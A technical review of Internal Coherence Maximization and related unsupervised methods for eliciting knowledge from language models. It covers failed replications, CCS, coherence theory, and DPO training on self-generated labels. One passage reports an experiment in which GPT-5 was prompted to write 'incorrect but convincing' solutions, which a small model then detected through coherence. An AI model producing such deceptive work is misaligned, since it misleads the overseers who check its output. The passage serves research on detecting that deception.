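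Shrivastava and colleagues tested the objective itself more fairly, on different datasets. They trained a probe to find labels that predict one another, and it did about as well as CCS. Both often came close to the best accuracy a probe reached with correct labels. The researchers argue that the two methods work in much the same way, because both favour a clear separation between "true" and "false" claims. If this also holds for the original benchmarks, most of ICM's lead over CCS came from prompting and fine-tuning.

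The wording of the tasks may also matter, but none of these experiments isolates it. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' announcement, who was also replicating ICM, thought that consistency mattered much more than mutual predictability. The commenter also pointed to the words that tell the model what to judge, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", but gave no figures. Each Alpaca claim is that one response is "more helpful and harmless" than the other, so every method compared gets this hint from a person.

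The simple methods also use the fact that the training sets contain roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims. Bootstrapping fills its prompts with equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels. In a dataset where 95% of the claims are correct, a balanced prompt would mislead the model about how often claims are correct.

### Golden labels gain more from extra data

GSM8K-verification and Alpaca have many more examples with golden labels than the original experiments used, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with around 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000. Accuracy with golden labels rose by about 10 percentage points. The label-free methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy, close to random guessing, within one or two passes over the data.

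The collapse occurred when the model, after each update, produced the labels for its next round of training. Labelling the whole dataset once and then training on those fixed labels prevented the collapse. But consistency rules with random few-shot prompts or bootstrapping still did no better on the large datasets than on the small ones. When zero-shot labels were made consistent, fixed labels also worked significantly worse on the small datasets than labels that the model updated as it learned.

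Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM with 30,000 examples. The basic search would need at least 450 million model calls to label that many in a single set. But the version that uses folds could handle them, and might still do better than the simple methods at this size. They think ICM might also fall behind golden labels.

They explain the difference by saying that a couple of thousand labels mostly elicit an ability the model already has, so the model's own labels can do nearly as well as correct ones. Thirty thousand correct labels probably teach it something new, and a model can't get new information from its own guesses. The claim that ICM matches golden labels therefore applies to small training sets. Anyone who has 30,000 reliable labels should probably use them, but nobody has such a dataset for the tasks that motivate ICM.

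### A stray space and a leaked answer key

Two flaws in the original experiments make the published numbers harder to interpret. First, the prompts ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually attaches a space to the beginning of the word that follows it. The text the model learned from therefore rarely contains a space as a separate token, except before numbers. In an example from Shrivastava and colleagues, the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt ends with a space, the continuation begins with a distance in kilometres.

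In the zero-shot prompts for the benchmark tasks, most of the model's likeliest next tokens were also numbers. The experiments still worked because the researchers compared only the probabilities of "True" and "False". When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, zero-shot accuracy improved slightly and accuracy with randomly labelled examples improved more.

The fault probably made the zero-shot baseline look worse, which would exaggerate ICM's improvement over it. But ICM used the same format, so its own accuracy may also have been too low. This weakens the comparison between ICM and the simple methods, because Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's scores from the original paper but measured their own methods with corrected prompts. They couldn't rerun ICM with the correction because they had trouble getting it to work.

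The second flaw is that the TruthfulQA consistency rule relies on the answer key. Wen and colleagues' blog post describes a different rule, under which two different answers to one question can't both be correct. That rule needs no answer key, but it would reject a correct labelling whenever a question had two acceptable answers.

The real rule can also help ICM through mutual predictability, besides letting one obvious mistake settle the labels of several claims. In the earlier example, a prompt with every label set to "True" would name four different cities as the biggest in Europe without a national government. These claims contradict each other, so the labels may be harder for the model to predict. The score would then favour "False" even if the model knew nothing about European cities.

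Nobody has measured how much the leak helps, but the original ablation gives a rough limit. The leak works through the consistency rule, and ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any such rule, so the leak probably explains only a modest part of ICM's result there. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule to keep the comparison equal, so the leak may also have raised the scores of their consistency methods on this benchmark. Their results for random labels and ordinary bootstrapping aren't affected, because those methods use no consistency rule.

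### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to those of training on the correct labels. They reran the experiments several times on different datasets to make sure the labels hadn't leaked into the training data. They also copied a dataset into a new file without its labels and ran ICM on the copy. One of the co-authors then replicated the findings independently with different code and another pretrained model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

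These checks make a simple programming error unlikely. They might not have exposed the TruthfulQA leak, because a file without labels could still contain the identifiers that show which answers must share a label. Team members ran the replication with Claude themselves, on a model whose pretrained version is not public, so outsiders can't repeat it.

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the code released by Wen and colleagues, who confirmed the settings, to try to label 256 examples from each of two datasets. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled the full set. Labelling 256 examples at random would usually give an accuracy between 44% and 56%, so the final labels were no better than random. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues about similar problems.

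In ordinary training, machine-learning researchers often check accuracy on a separate set of labelled examples and stop when it begins to fall, which they call early stopping. ICM can't be stopped at its peak this way in the cases it is meant for, because they have no reliable labels to check against. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore considered it unfair to report the peak, especially since the period of high accuracy was short.

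ICM's own score is unlikely to help either. The search usually rejects changes that lower the score by much, so the score probably didn't fall much while accuracy on Alpaca collapsed. If so, the search was moving towards labels that were more coherent by its own measure but less correct. Alternatively, the released code may differ from the code behind the published results. Even a small difference, such as averaging the predictability of the labels instead of summing it, could change which labelling scores highest.

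ICM has worked for at least one group outside the original team. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used it to label 2,024 examples sampled from a large collection of everyday moral judgements. They tested four pretrained models, two from the Llama family and two from other developers. ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model, so the search can label a dataset of this size without collapsing. This result doesn't confirm the published figures for Alpaca or the blog posts, because it covers only moral judgements.

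In forum comments up to June 2026, Jiaxin Wen, the ICM paper's first author, argued that unsupervised elicitation could work for superhuman models, but didn't address the failed reproduction. To settle the question, someone would need to run ICM on the original benchmarks with corrected prompts and a TruthfulQA rule that doesn't use the answer key, and record the score and accuracy at every step.

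## Why coherent labels might also be correct

ICM gives a set of labels a high score if a pretrained model can predict each label from the rest. It never checks the labels against the world, so a consistent set of mistakes could also score well. The argument for expecting correct labels is roughly that keeping track of what is true helps a model predict text, because true statements describe the same world and constrain one another. Errors have many different causes, so one error usually gives little help in predicting the next. The most coherent labelling should therefore be the one that separates true claims from false ones.

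However, some errors are consistent with one another. A popular misconception, a political outlook or one person's beliefs can each make many answers predictable from a few others. Researchers ran into this problem with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the older method that ICM beat by a wide margin.

### The CCS loss

Burns, Ye and colleagues published CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), and Collin Burns later co-authored the ICM paper. They turn each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and one with the answer "no" ($x^-$), and record the network's internal activations for both. They subtract the average activation of each group, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting which answer a statement contains. The probe then converts the activations of a statement into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and training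 minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs:

$$L = \big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. Answering 0.5 for everything would also make it zero, so the second term penalizes uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero. But 0 and 1 also give zero, so someone has to determine separately which end of the scale means "true".

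Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was about four percentage points more accurate on average than zero-shot prompting. It also stayed accurate when prompts misled the model into giving wrong answers. These results suggest that the model's activations contain information about truth that doesn't always appear in its output.

### Any feature can pass a consistency test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a low CCS loss is not by itself evidence of knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output 1 for $x^+$ and 0 for $x^-$ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Every pair then gets one confident "true" and one confident "false", so the loss is zero, although the probe has only learned to detect that property. They also showed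 that any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but classifies the questions completely differently.

The proof allows the probe to be any function, whereas a real CCS probe is linear and can only find features that the activations represent in a simple way. Truth might be one of few such features. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tested real probes. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and other unsupervised methods often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive. In another, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the review, and the probes tended to recover Alice's opinion. Probes trained on correct labels still found the sentiment of the reviews, so the activations did contain that information, but the unsupervised methods had found a more prominent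 feature.

### What mutual predictability rules out

Wen and colleagues cite this result and present mutual predictability as their answer to it, and it does answer the proof. If labels depended on whether a question had an even number of letters, a pretrained model would probably still predict the next label with close to 50% accuracy after 160 examples, because it reads text as tokens and is bad at counting letters. Almost all of the arbitrary labellings that satisfy CCS would also score badly, because the model couldn't predict them from examples either.

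Labels can be mutually predictable without being correct. If every claim ending in "Banana" is labelled "True" and every claim ending in "Shed" is labelled "False", a model can pick up the pattern from a few examples and predict the remaining labels almost perfectly. When the claims are about film reviews, this labelling could even score higher than the correct one, because every model has some uncertainty when it judges reviews. Mutual predictability narrows what the labels could track from every possible feature to those the model can easily learn from examples, but truth is only one of those.

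ICM's prompt gives it some help in this competition. Each label follows the words "I think this Claim is", so what the model has learned about "True" and "False" can pull the search towards truth from the first few labels. This also makes ICM less likely to label all the true claims false and all the false claims true. Later stress tests examine whether the pull is strong enough to overcome a prominent distraction.

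On the three main benchmarks, ICM was clearly more accurate than CCS:

| Benchmark | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Wen and colleagues chose the best layer and the better direction for CCS on each benchmark, which requires correct labels. Its 53.0% on Alpaca may therefore be due to chance. On a test set of 933 comparisons, a probe that guessed at random would typically score more than a point away from 50%, and taking the best result from dozens of layers would raise the score.

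The gap is widest on TruthfulQA, where ICM's consistency rule used the answer key. Shrivastava and colleagues' probe experiment suggested that prompting and fine-tuning may also account for much of ICM's lead. So although the table is good evidence that ICM is the better method, it only weakly supports the claim that mutual predictability finds truth where consistency fails.

### A control with equally accurate labels

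Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels work well only because pretrained models tolerate label noise. If any labels with, say, 85% accuracy worked about as well as golden ones, ICM's results would be little evidence about coherence. The researchers made a set of randomly perturbed labels with the same accuracy as ICM's and used each set in many-shot prompts for pretrained Llama models. ICM's labels led to substantially better predictions every time. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

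This rules out the simplest version of the noise explanation. The two sets had the same number of errors, so the difference must come from which examples were mislabelled. Random errors give similar claims opposite labels, which makes it harder for the model to learn the intended rule. ICM chooses labels that the model can easily predict, so its errors should interfere much less with learning the rule.

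However, the control can't show that coherent labels are more likely to be correct, because it holds correctness fixed. It shows that they are good at bringing out the model's own view of a task. They then produce accurate predictions if that view is accurate, as it seems to be on these benchmarks. A harder test would use a topic on which the model has a consistent misconception. (A similar accuracy-matched test on opinions comes up in the discussion of values.)

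The result might also differ with more data. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, most examples of any kind still have the right label, and a model fine-tuned on enough of them can learn to ignore the exceptions. If the errors all concern percentages, the model learns a wrong rule about percentages, and more labels of the same kind reinforce it. Many-shot prompts have room for few examples, and random errors do the most damage when examples are few. Wen and colleagues didn't repeat the control with fine-tuning.

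### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They consider complete sets of answers, with one answer $a_n$ to each question $q_n$, and define the coherence of a set as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(a_n \mid q_n,\ \text{the earlier questions and answers}\big)$$

The logarithm has base 2, so $-\chi$ is the number of bits needed to write down the answers in a code based on the model's probabilities. Answers that follow a pattern the model has learned take fewer bits than unrelated answers. Maximizing coherence is therefore a form of regularization, the standard machine-learning practice of penalizing complicated hypotheses to keep a model from just memorizing its data.

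The definition assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference. This is true of exact Bayesian prediction but only approximately true of language models, whose answers can change when the examples in a prompt are rearranged. Qiu and colleagues describe the size of the resulting error as an open problem.

They illustrate coherence with a choice of sauces for burgers and fries. In their example, a person has a 30% chance of having mayonnaise on both. Otherwise, the person has mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, with a 17.5% chance of each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with $\chi = -1.74$ compared with $-2.51$ for mustard and ketchup. Yet mayonnaise isn't the most popular choice for either food, since mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 35%.

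The example also shows that the most coherent set of answers may not be the most accurate one, even if a model's probabilities are exactly right. Answering "mayonnaise" twice gives the best chance of getting both questions right. But on average it gets only 30% of the answers right, while "mustard" and "ketchup" get 35%, and benchmarks measure the average.

### How debate, bootstrapping and ICM fit the theory

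In debate, two copies of a model argue for and against a claim and revise their arguments in reply to each other. Qiu and colleagues treat this as Gibbs sampling with only two questions, "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?" Each debater resamples its answer given the other's current one, as in Gibbs sampling, so they regard debate as an exact instance of coherence optimization. Their version omits the judge who decides the winner in the original proposal for debate, so the result covers how well the arguments fit together but not which side is right.

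The equivalence also depends on the debaters taking turns. In the paper's pseudocode, both write at the same time, each responding to the other's previous message. If one debater began with mayonnaise on burgers and the other with ketchup on fries, they would never agree. The first would drop mayonnaise to match the second's ketchup, while the second would adopt mayonnaise to match the first's burger, and they would keep swapping every round.

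The theory covers a simple form of bootstrapping that goes through the questions once and adds each answer to the prompt for the next. If the model samples at the ordinary temperature, it produces each set of answers with exactly its joint probability. Lowering the temperature should concentrate the samples on the most coherent sets. However, Qiu and colleagues guarantee that bootstrapping stays close to this ideal only for small changes in temperature, and only under an extra assumption about how quickly the influence of earlier answers stabilises. Their theorem doesn't cover the several rounds of relabelling that Shrivastava and colleagues used.

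ICM's two-way objective is closely related to coherence. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two nearly match once the prompt has enough examples that adding more hardly changes the predictions. With few examples they can differ, so the theoretical results about coherence don't automatically apply to ICM.

### A guarantee that needs labels

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is about semi-supervised learning, where a learner has many questions and the correct answers to some of them. The learner picks the set of answers that does best on the $N$ known labels after subtracting a penalty for a long description. If $K$ is the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers to all the questions, then with probability $1 - \delta$

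$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{4K + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

This captures the intuition that coherence helps when the truth is easy for the model to describe, but the guarantee is weak. If, for illustration, the model gives each correct label for 2,000 true-or-false questions a probability of 0.9 given the earlier labels, $K$ is about 304 bits. Even with 2,000 known labels and 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy is only 22%, well below guessing. ICM has no known labels, and as $N$ shrinks towards zero, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

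The main theorem shows that the best model for measuring description length is the one closest to the process that generates the correct answers, because that model maximizes a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

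This last step matters most for ICM, but it's an argument about practice and not part of the proof. A pretrained model approximates what people write, and people write many false things, including the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. The theorem therefore supports using a pretrained model to measure coherence only to the extent that what people write is a good guide to correct answers.

The theorem also assumes that $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is much larger than the description length. In the example, the probability $\delta$ would have to be far below one in $10^{91}$. Making $\log_2(1/\delta)$ ten times the description length would satisfy the assumption, but the bound would be below zero unless the learner had more than 6,080 known labels for its 2,000 questions.

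Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing a lower bound means little. One can subtract something from any valid bound and call a method optimal for the result, and a method with the best worst case can still lose to others on typical problems. They also say they haven't compared coherence with other regularizers using the same amount of computing power, and they call this comparison the most important direction for future work.

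### The case without labels

To explain how coherence could work without labels, Qiu and colleagues point out that a pretrained model has already learned from a great deal of text. A basic rule of probability connects that text with the new labels:

$$P(\text{labels} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{text}) = P(\text{labels}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{labels})$$

The text is fixed, so the most probable labels given the text are those that maximise the right-hand side. They have to be both simple and consistent with the training text. A conspiracy theory may be coherent, but it makes much of the ordinary training text improbable, so it should be less probable than the truth.

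This explanation is persuasive, and it is why coherence under a pretrained model is a stronger test than coherence alone. But ICM is meant for maximizing coherence by itself, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture, and have not proved, that this is equivalent to learning from known labels with a penalty. The conjecture requires the right number of unlabelled questions, and their argument for it relies on two approximations that they don't prove.

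They also accept that the search can end with answers that are coherent but false. To avoid this, they require the true answers to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. That requirement looks too weak, because the search is for the most coherent set. The true answers could be much more coherent than average and still be less coherent than a set based on a popular myth.

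### Small experiments on coherence and truth

Qiu and colleagues found that a very weak model could detect deception in work far beyond its own ability if they measured coherence. They asked GPT-5 to solve collections of about five related problems in applied mathematics, either honestly or with solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions. But when Qiu and colleagues measured how much more probable the solutions in a collection became when considered together, the honest ones scored higher.

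The deception came from a prompt, and Qiu and colleagues note that the signal might not carry over to deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training. Five solutions that all rely on the same false assumption might also support one another well.

In a second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly rewrote its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Over 100 runs of the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. On 200 problems outside the sampling process, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. But the best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through, so accuracy often fell as the search continued. The 45.9% figure is somewhat inflated because picking the best of 40 rounds partly selects for luck. Runs sometimes collapsed when the model sampled only from the current answers, so Qiu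 and colleagues had to mix in answers based on the initial prompt. They recommend stopping early, which requires a way to measure accuracy.

The clearest case of coherence going wrong involved 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds, Claude 3.5 Haiku's science answers drifted towards the style of its emotional ones. An answer about photosynthesis came to include "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other setups gave less consistent results. Still, a shared tone makes answers easier to predict from one another, even though tone has no bearing on whether they are true.

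### Moving a model to the nearest coherent one

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) uses a narrower definition of coherence, in which a model is coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to inputs that mean the same thing, such as a question and its paraphrase. Their method, called projection, replaces a model with the nearest coherent one. It measures distance with Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared distance and KL divergence.

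Their central theorem assumes that the ideal model is itself coherent and belongs to the set of models under consideration, which must be convex, meaning that any average of two models in the set is also in it. The projection is then never further from the ideal than the original model was:

$$B(\text{ideal}, \text{new}) \le B(\text{ideal}, \text{old}) - B(\text{new}, \text{old})$$

For squared distance, this works like Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a question and 0.2 for an equally common paraphrase of it. The nearest coherent model gives 0.55 for both. If the correct answer is "yes", the average squared error falls from 0.325 to 0.2025. If it is "no", the error falls from 0.425 to 0.3025. The error falls by 0.1225 in both cases, so we can make this improvement without knowing the correct answer.

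But a smaller distance doesn't always mean more correct answers. If the correct answer is "no", the original model was right on the paraphrase, while the new one is wrong on both wordings. Its squared error has improved, but its accuracy has fallen from 50% to zero. Projection makes a model's answers consistent, but it can make them all wrong when most of the model's confidence is on the wrong side.

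It seems safe to assume that the ideal model is coherent across true paraphrases, but the assumption fails if two inputs only look equivalent, for instance because a rewording slightly changed the meaning. Mohri and colleagues therefore prove a version of the result for an ideal model that is only nearly coherent. With squared distance, the projection still guarantees an improvement if the ideal model's distance from coherence is less than a quarter of the distance the projection moves the original model. For KL divergence, the condition gets stricter as the smallest probabilities shrink. If every probability must be at least 1%, the threshold is 1/40,000 instead of a quarter. The convexity requirement is also hard to meet in practice, since averaging the outputs of two neural networks doesn't generally give something that a single network of the same size can reproduce.

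The work is purely theoretical, and its main theorem applies more directly to ICM's consistency rules than to mutual predictability. The theorem holds for any convex set of constraints, including the requirement that the probabilities of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" add up to 1. This gives a reason to expect some benefit from reconciling a model's verdicts on such a pair, which fits the large effect of consistency that Shrivastava and colleagues found in fine-tuning. But the guarantee doesn't cover ICM's next step, which turns probabilities into definite labels, so that a reconciled probability of 0.55 becomes "True".

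## Turning self-made labels into a tuned model

ICM's search labels claims "True" or "False" without changing the model's weights, so researchers still have to train a model on the labels. They can fine-tune a model to predict the labels, which teaches it to judge answers. They can also train a model to write answers, by using the labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning or to build preference pairs for DPO.

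### Fine-tuning a judge

The training data for a judge consists of claims and their labels. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model continues "I think this Claim is" with the assigned label. The tuned model can then judge a new claim without examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues adjusted all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

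This doesn't train the model to write solutions, though someone could still have a model write several and let the judge pick one. To improve the model that writes the solutions, they could fine-tune it on those labelled "True". But as *PIPA* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2025) points out, this makes no use of the solutions labelled "False".

### Training a reward model and then a writer

A reward model learns from comparisons. Each one contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). Training adjusts the scores $r$ to make this loss small:

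$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response wins. Training produces a network that can score any response, including unlabelled ones.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that maximize the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

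For their assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues trained the reward model on 5,000 self-labelled comparisons and ran 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. During those episodes, the reward model scored new responses that ICM had not labelled. If it has learned a wrong rule from the labels, it will apply that rule throughout the run.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same trade-off between reward and drift. For any reward function $r$, the best possible model is

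$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In other words, it takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But solving the equation for the reward gives

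$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model's loss needs only that difference. Substituting it gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big), \quad \text{where } g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

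Training minimizes the average of this loss over all preference pairs. The gain $g(y)$ is how far the log-probability of response $y$ has risen above its log-probability under the reference model. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The prompt, the two responses, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are defined as before, and the logarithms are natural.

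Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the two models are identical, so both gains are 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Now suppose the chosen response has gained 5 nats against the reference model and the rejected one has lost 5. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times 5 - 0.1 \times (-5) = 1$. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, the loss falls to 0.313. A change of 5 nats (units of natural logarithm) makes a response about 148 times more or less probable, but spread over a 200-token solution, it is only about 2.5% per token.

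The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would also be 0.313 if the chosen response had lost 5 nats and the rejected one 15. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that DPO therefore doesn't require the chosen response to become more probable. A falling loss on maths problems doesn't show that the model has become more likely to write the correct solutions.

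### Building the pairs

ICM's labels for comparisons are already preference pairs, but its labels for maths solutions need converting into pairs. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a self-published article based on codelion's code, describes a simple way to do this. A model writes eight solutions to each question, at sampling temperatures from 0.3 to 1.7 so that they vary. ICM labels each solution, and the code pairs every "True" solution with every "False" one from the same question.

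If ICM labels five of the eight solutions true and three false, the question provides $5 \times 3 = 15$ pairs. A four–four split gives 16 pairs and a seven–one split only 7, so questions with evenly divided labels have more influence on training. Eight solutions with the same label give no pairs. The article reports 15,432 pairs from 8,792 questions. Every question with mixed labels gives at least 7 pairs, so if the dataset contains all the possible pairs, at most 2,204 questions (about a quarter) contributed to it.

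Because DPO needs both labels, it has no pairs to train on if ICM's search collapses and labels every solution "False". A judge fine-tuned on the same labels would learn to reject everything. However, pairing also leaves out the questions that the model reliably gets right. Wang and colleagues discuss an alternative, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses marked as good or bad rather than from pairs.

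Graded scores for the responses allow just one pair per question. *Semantic Voting* (2025) pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so each question counts equally and the gap in scores within each pair is as large as possible.

### When some of the labels are wrong

A preference pair depends on two labels, and either can be wrong. ICM reached 77% accuracy on GSM8K-verification. If 77% of chosen solutions are correct, 77% of rejected ones are incorrect, and the errors are independent, both labels would be right in $0.77^2$, or about 59%, of pairs. Both would be wrong in $0.23^2$, or about 5%, which would reverse the pair. In the other 35%, only one label would be wrong, so the pair would compare two correct solutions or two incorrect ones.

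This is less harmful than it may sound. About 92% of the pairs that compare a correct solution with an incorrect one are in the right order. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that opposite preferences in a DPO dataset offset one another and that training favours the majority, which here would be the correct order. A pair of equally good solutions still trains the model to prefer something, such as a shorter explanation, but these preferences should mostly cancel out if they are random.

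The result changes if the solutions are mostly correct. An overall accuracy of 77% doesn't mean that "True" and "False" labels are equally reliable. If 90% of the solutions are correct, and ICM recognizes 77% of the correct ones and 77% of the incorrect ones, about 97% of its "True" labels are right but only 27% of its "False" labels. The table compares this case with two others:

| Assumption | Right order | Reversed | Two correct or two incorrect solutions |
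|---|---|---|---|
| Each label is right 77% of the time, with independent errors | 59% | 5% | 35% |
| The same, but the two labels in a pair are always right or wrong together | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 90% of solutions are correct, with independent errors | 26% | 2% | 71% |

DPO also gives some mislabelled pairs extra influence, because its update rule weights a pair more heavily the more the model favours the rejected response. In the worked example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 as the model shifts towards the chosen response. If the model learns the correct rule from other pairs and moves 10 nats towards the rejected response in a pair whose label is reversed, that pair's weight rises to 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without the weighting, so removing it isn't an easy solution.

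In tests on a safety dataset, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to random reversals of 10% to 30% of the pairs. One remedy corrects the loss for a known error rate $\epsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{corrected loss} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell - \epsilon\,\ell'}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

Here $\ell$ is the pair's ordinary DPO loss, and $\ell'$ is its loss with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Subtracting $\ell'$ removes the average effect of reversed pairs. But estimating $\epsilon$ for ICM would require some correct labels, and the formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to be reversed.

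### Coherent errors are not independent

ICM searches for labels that are easy to predict from one another, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose five of the eight solutions to a problem reach the same wrong answer and the other three are correct. If ICM accepts the wrong answer, its consistency rule forces it to reject the correct one. It may then label all five incorrect solutions "True", which reverses all 15 pairs. If errors were independent, the expected number of reversed pairs would be less than one.

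Errors can also follow a shared rule across questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows why this matters for GRPO, which adds up the updates from many questions at each training step. Random errors change the total in unrelated directions, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The effect of correct labels grows in proportion to the number of questions, as does the effect of errors that follow a shared rule. A larger batch therefore makes random errors weaker relative to the correct labels, but does not do the same for shared errors.

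They tested this by flipping correct labels on maths solutions from a small pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or for the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. They then measured how well the expected update agreed with the one from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With about 20% of labels flipped, agreement was 1.01 for random flips (sampling error can push the estimate above 1) and 0.29 for flips based on length. With about 31% flipped by length, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from correct answers.

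Wilson and colleagues didn't test ICM or DPO. In their experiments, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as random errors. But majority voting handles each question separately, while ICM looks for a pattern that fits them all, so there is reason to worry that ICM's errors are more related. In the earlier accuracy-matched control, ICM's errors did less harm than random ones, but that test used only many-shot prompts.

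A shared bias doesn't always ruin training. The damage depends on how far the bias conflicts with being correct. An off-the-shelf reward model that favoured certain kinds of response on every question still reached an agreement of 0.98 in the same experiments. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated an annotator bias tied to an irrelevant feature of the responses. When the features followed a normal distribution, the bias harmed the learned preferences no more than random errors did. Differences between methods appeared when the features were skewed.

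Some methods try to detect wrong labels during training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each pair is reversed and corrects those that seem to be. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair got a higher estimate than an unmodified one about 73% of the time. ICM's errors would probably be harder to find, because its search already removes many labels that don't fit the others, so the remaining mistakes are more likely to fit.

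### What happens to a label's confidence

ICM calculates a probability for each label it chooses, but ordinary fine-tuning on the final labels ignores this, so a label at 0.55 counts as much as one at 0.99. The judge still outputs a probability for each new claim. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning gave a 4-billion-parameter model well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. With self-made labels, however, a well-calibrated judge's confidence would match how often ICM agrees with it, which may differ from how often it is right.

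Training a reward model on definite labels also discards their original confidence, but the model's scores introduce new differences in strength. In reinforcement learning, a response that scores far above the alternatives has more effect than one that scores slightly above them. These gaps can be misleading, because a mistake shared by many labels can also produce a large gap.

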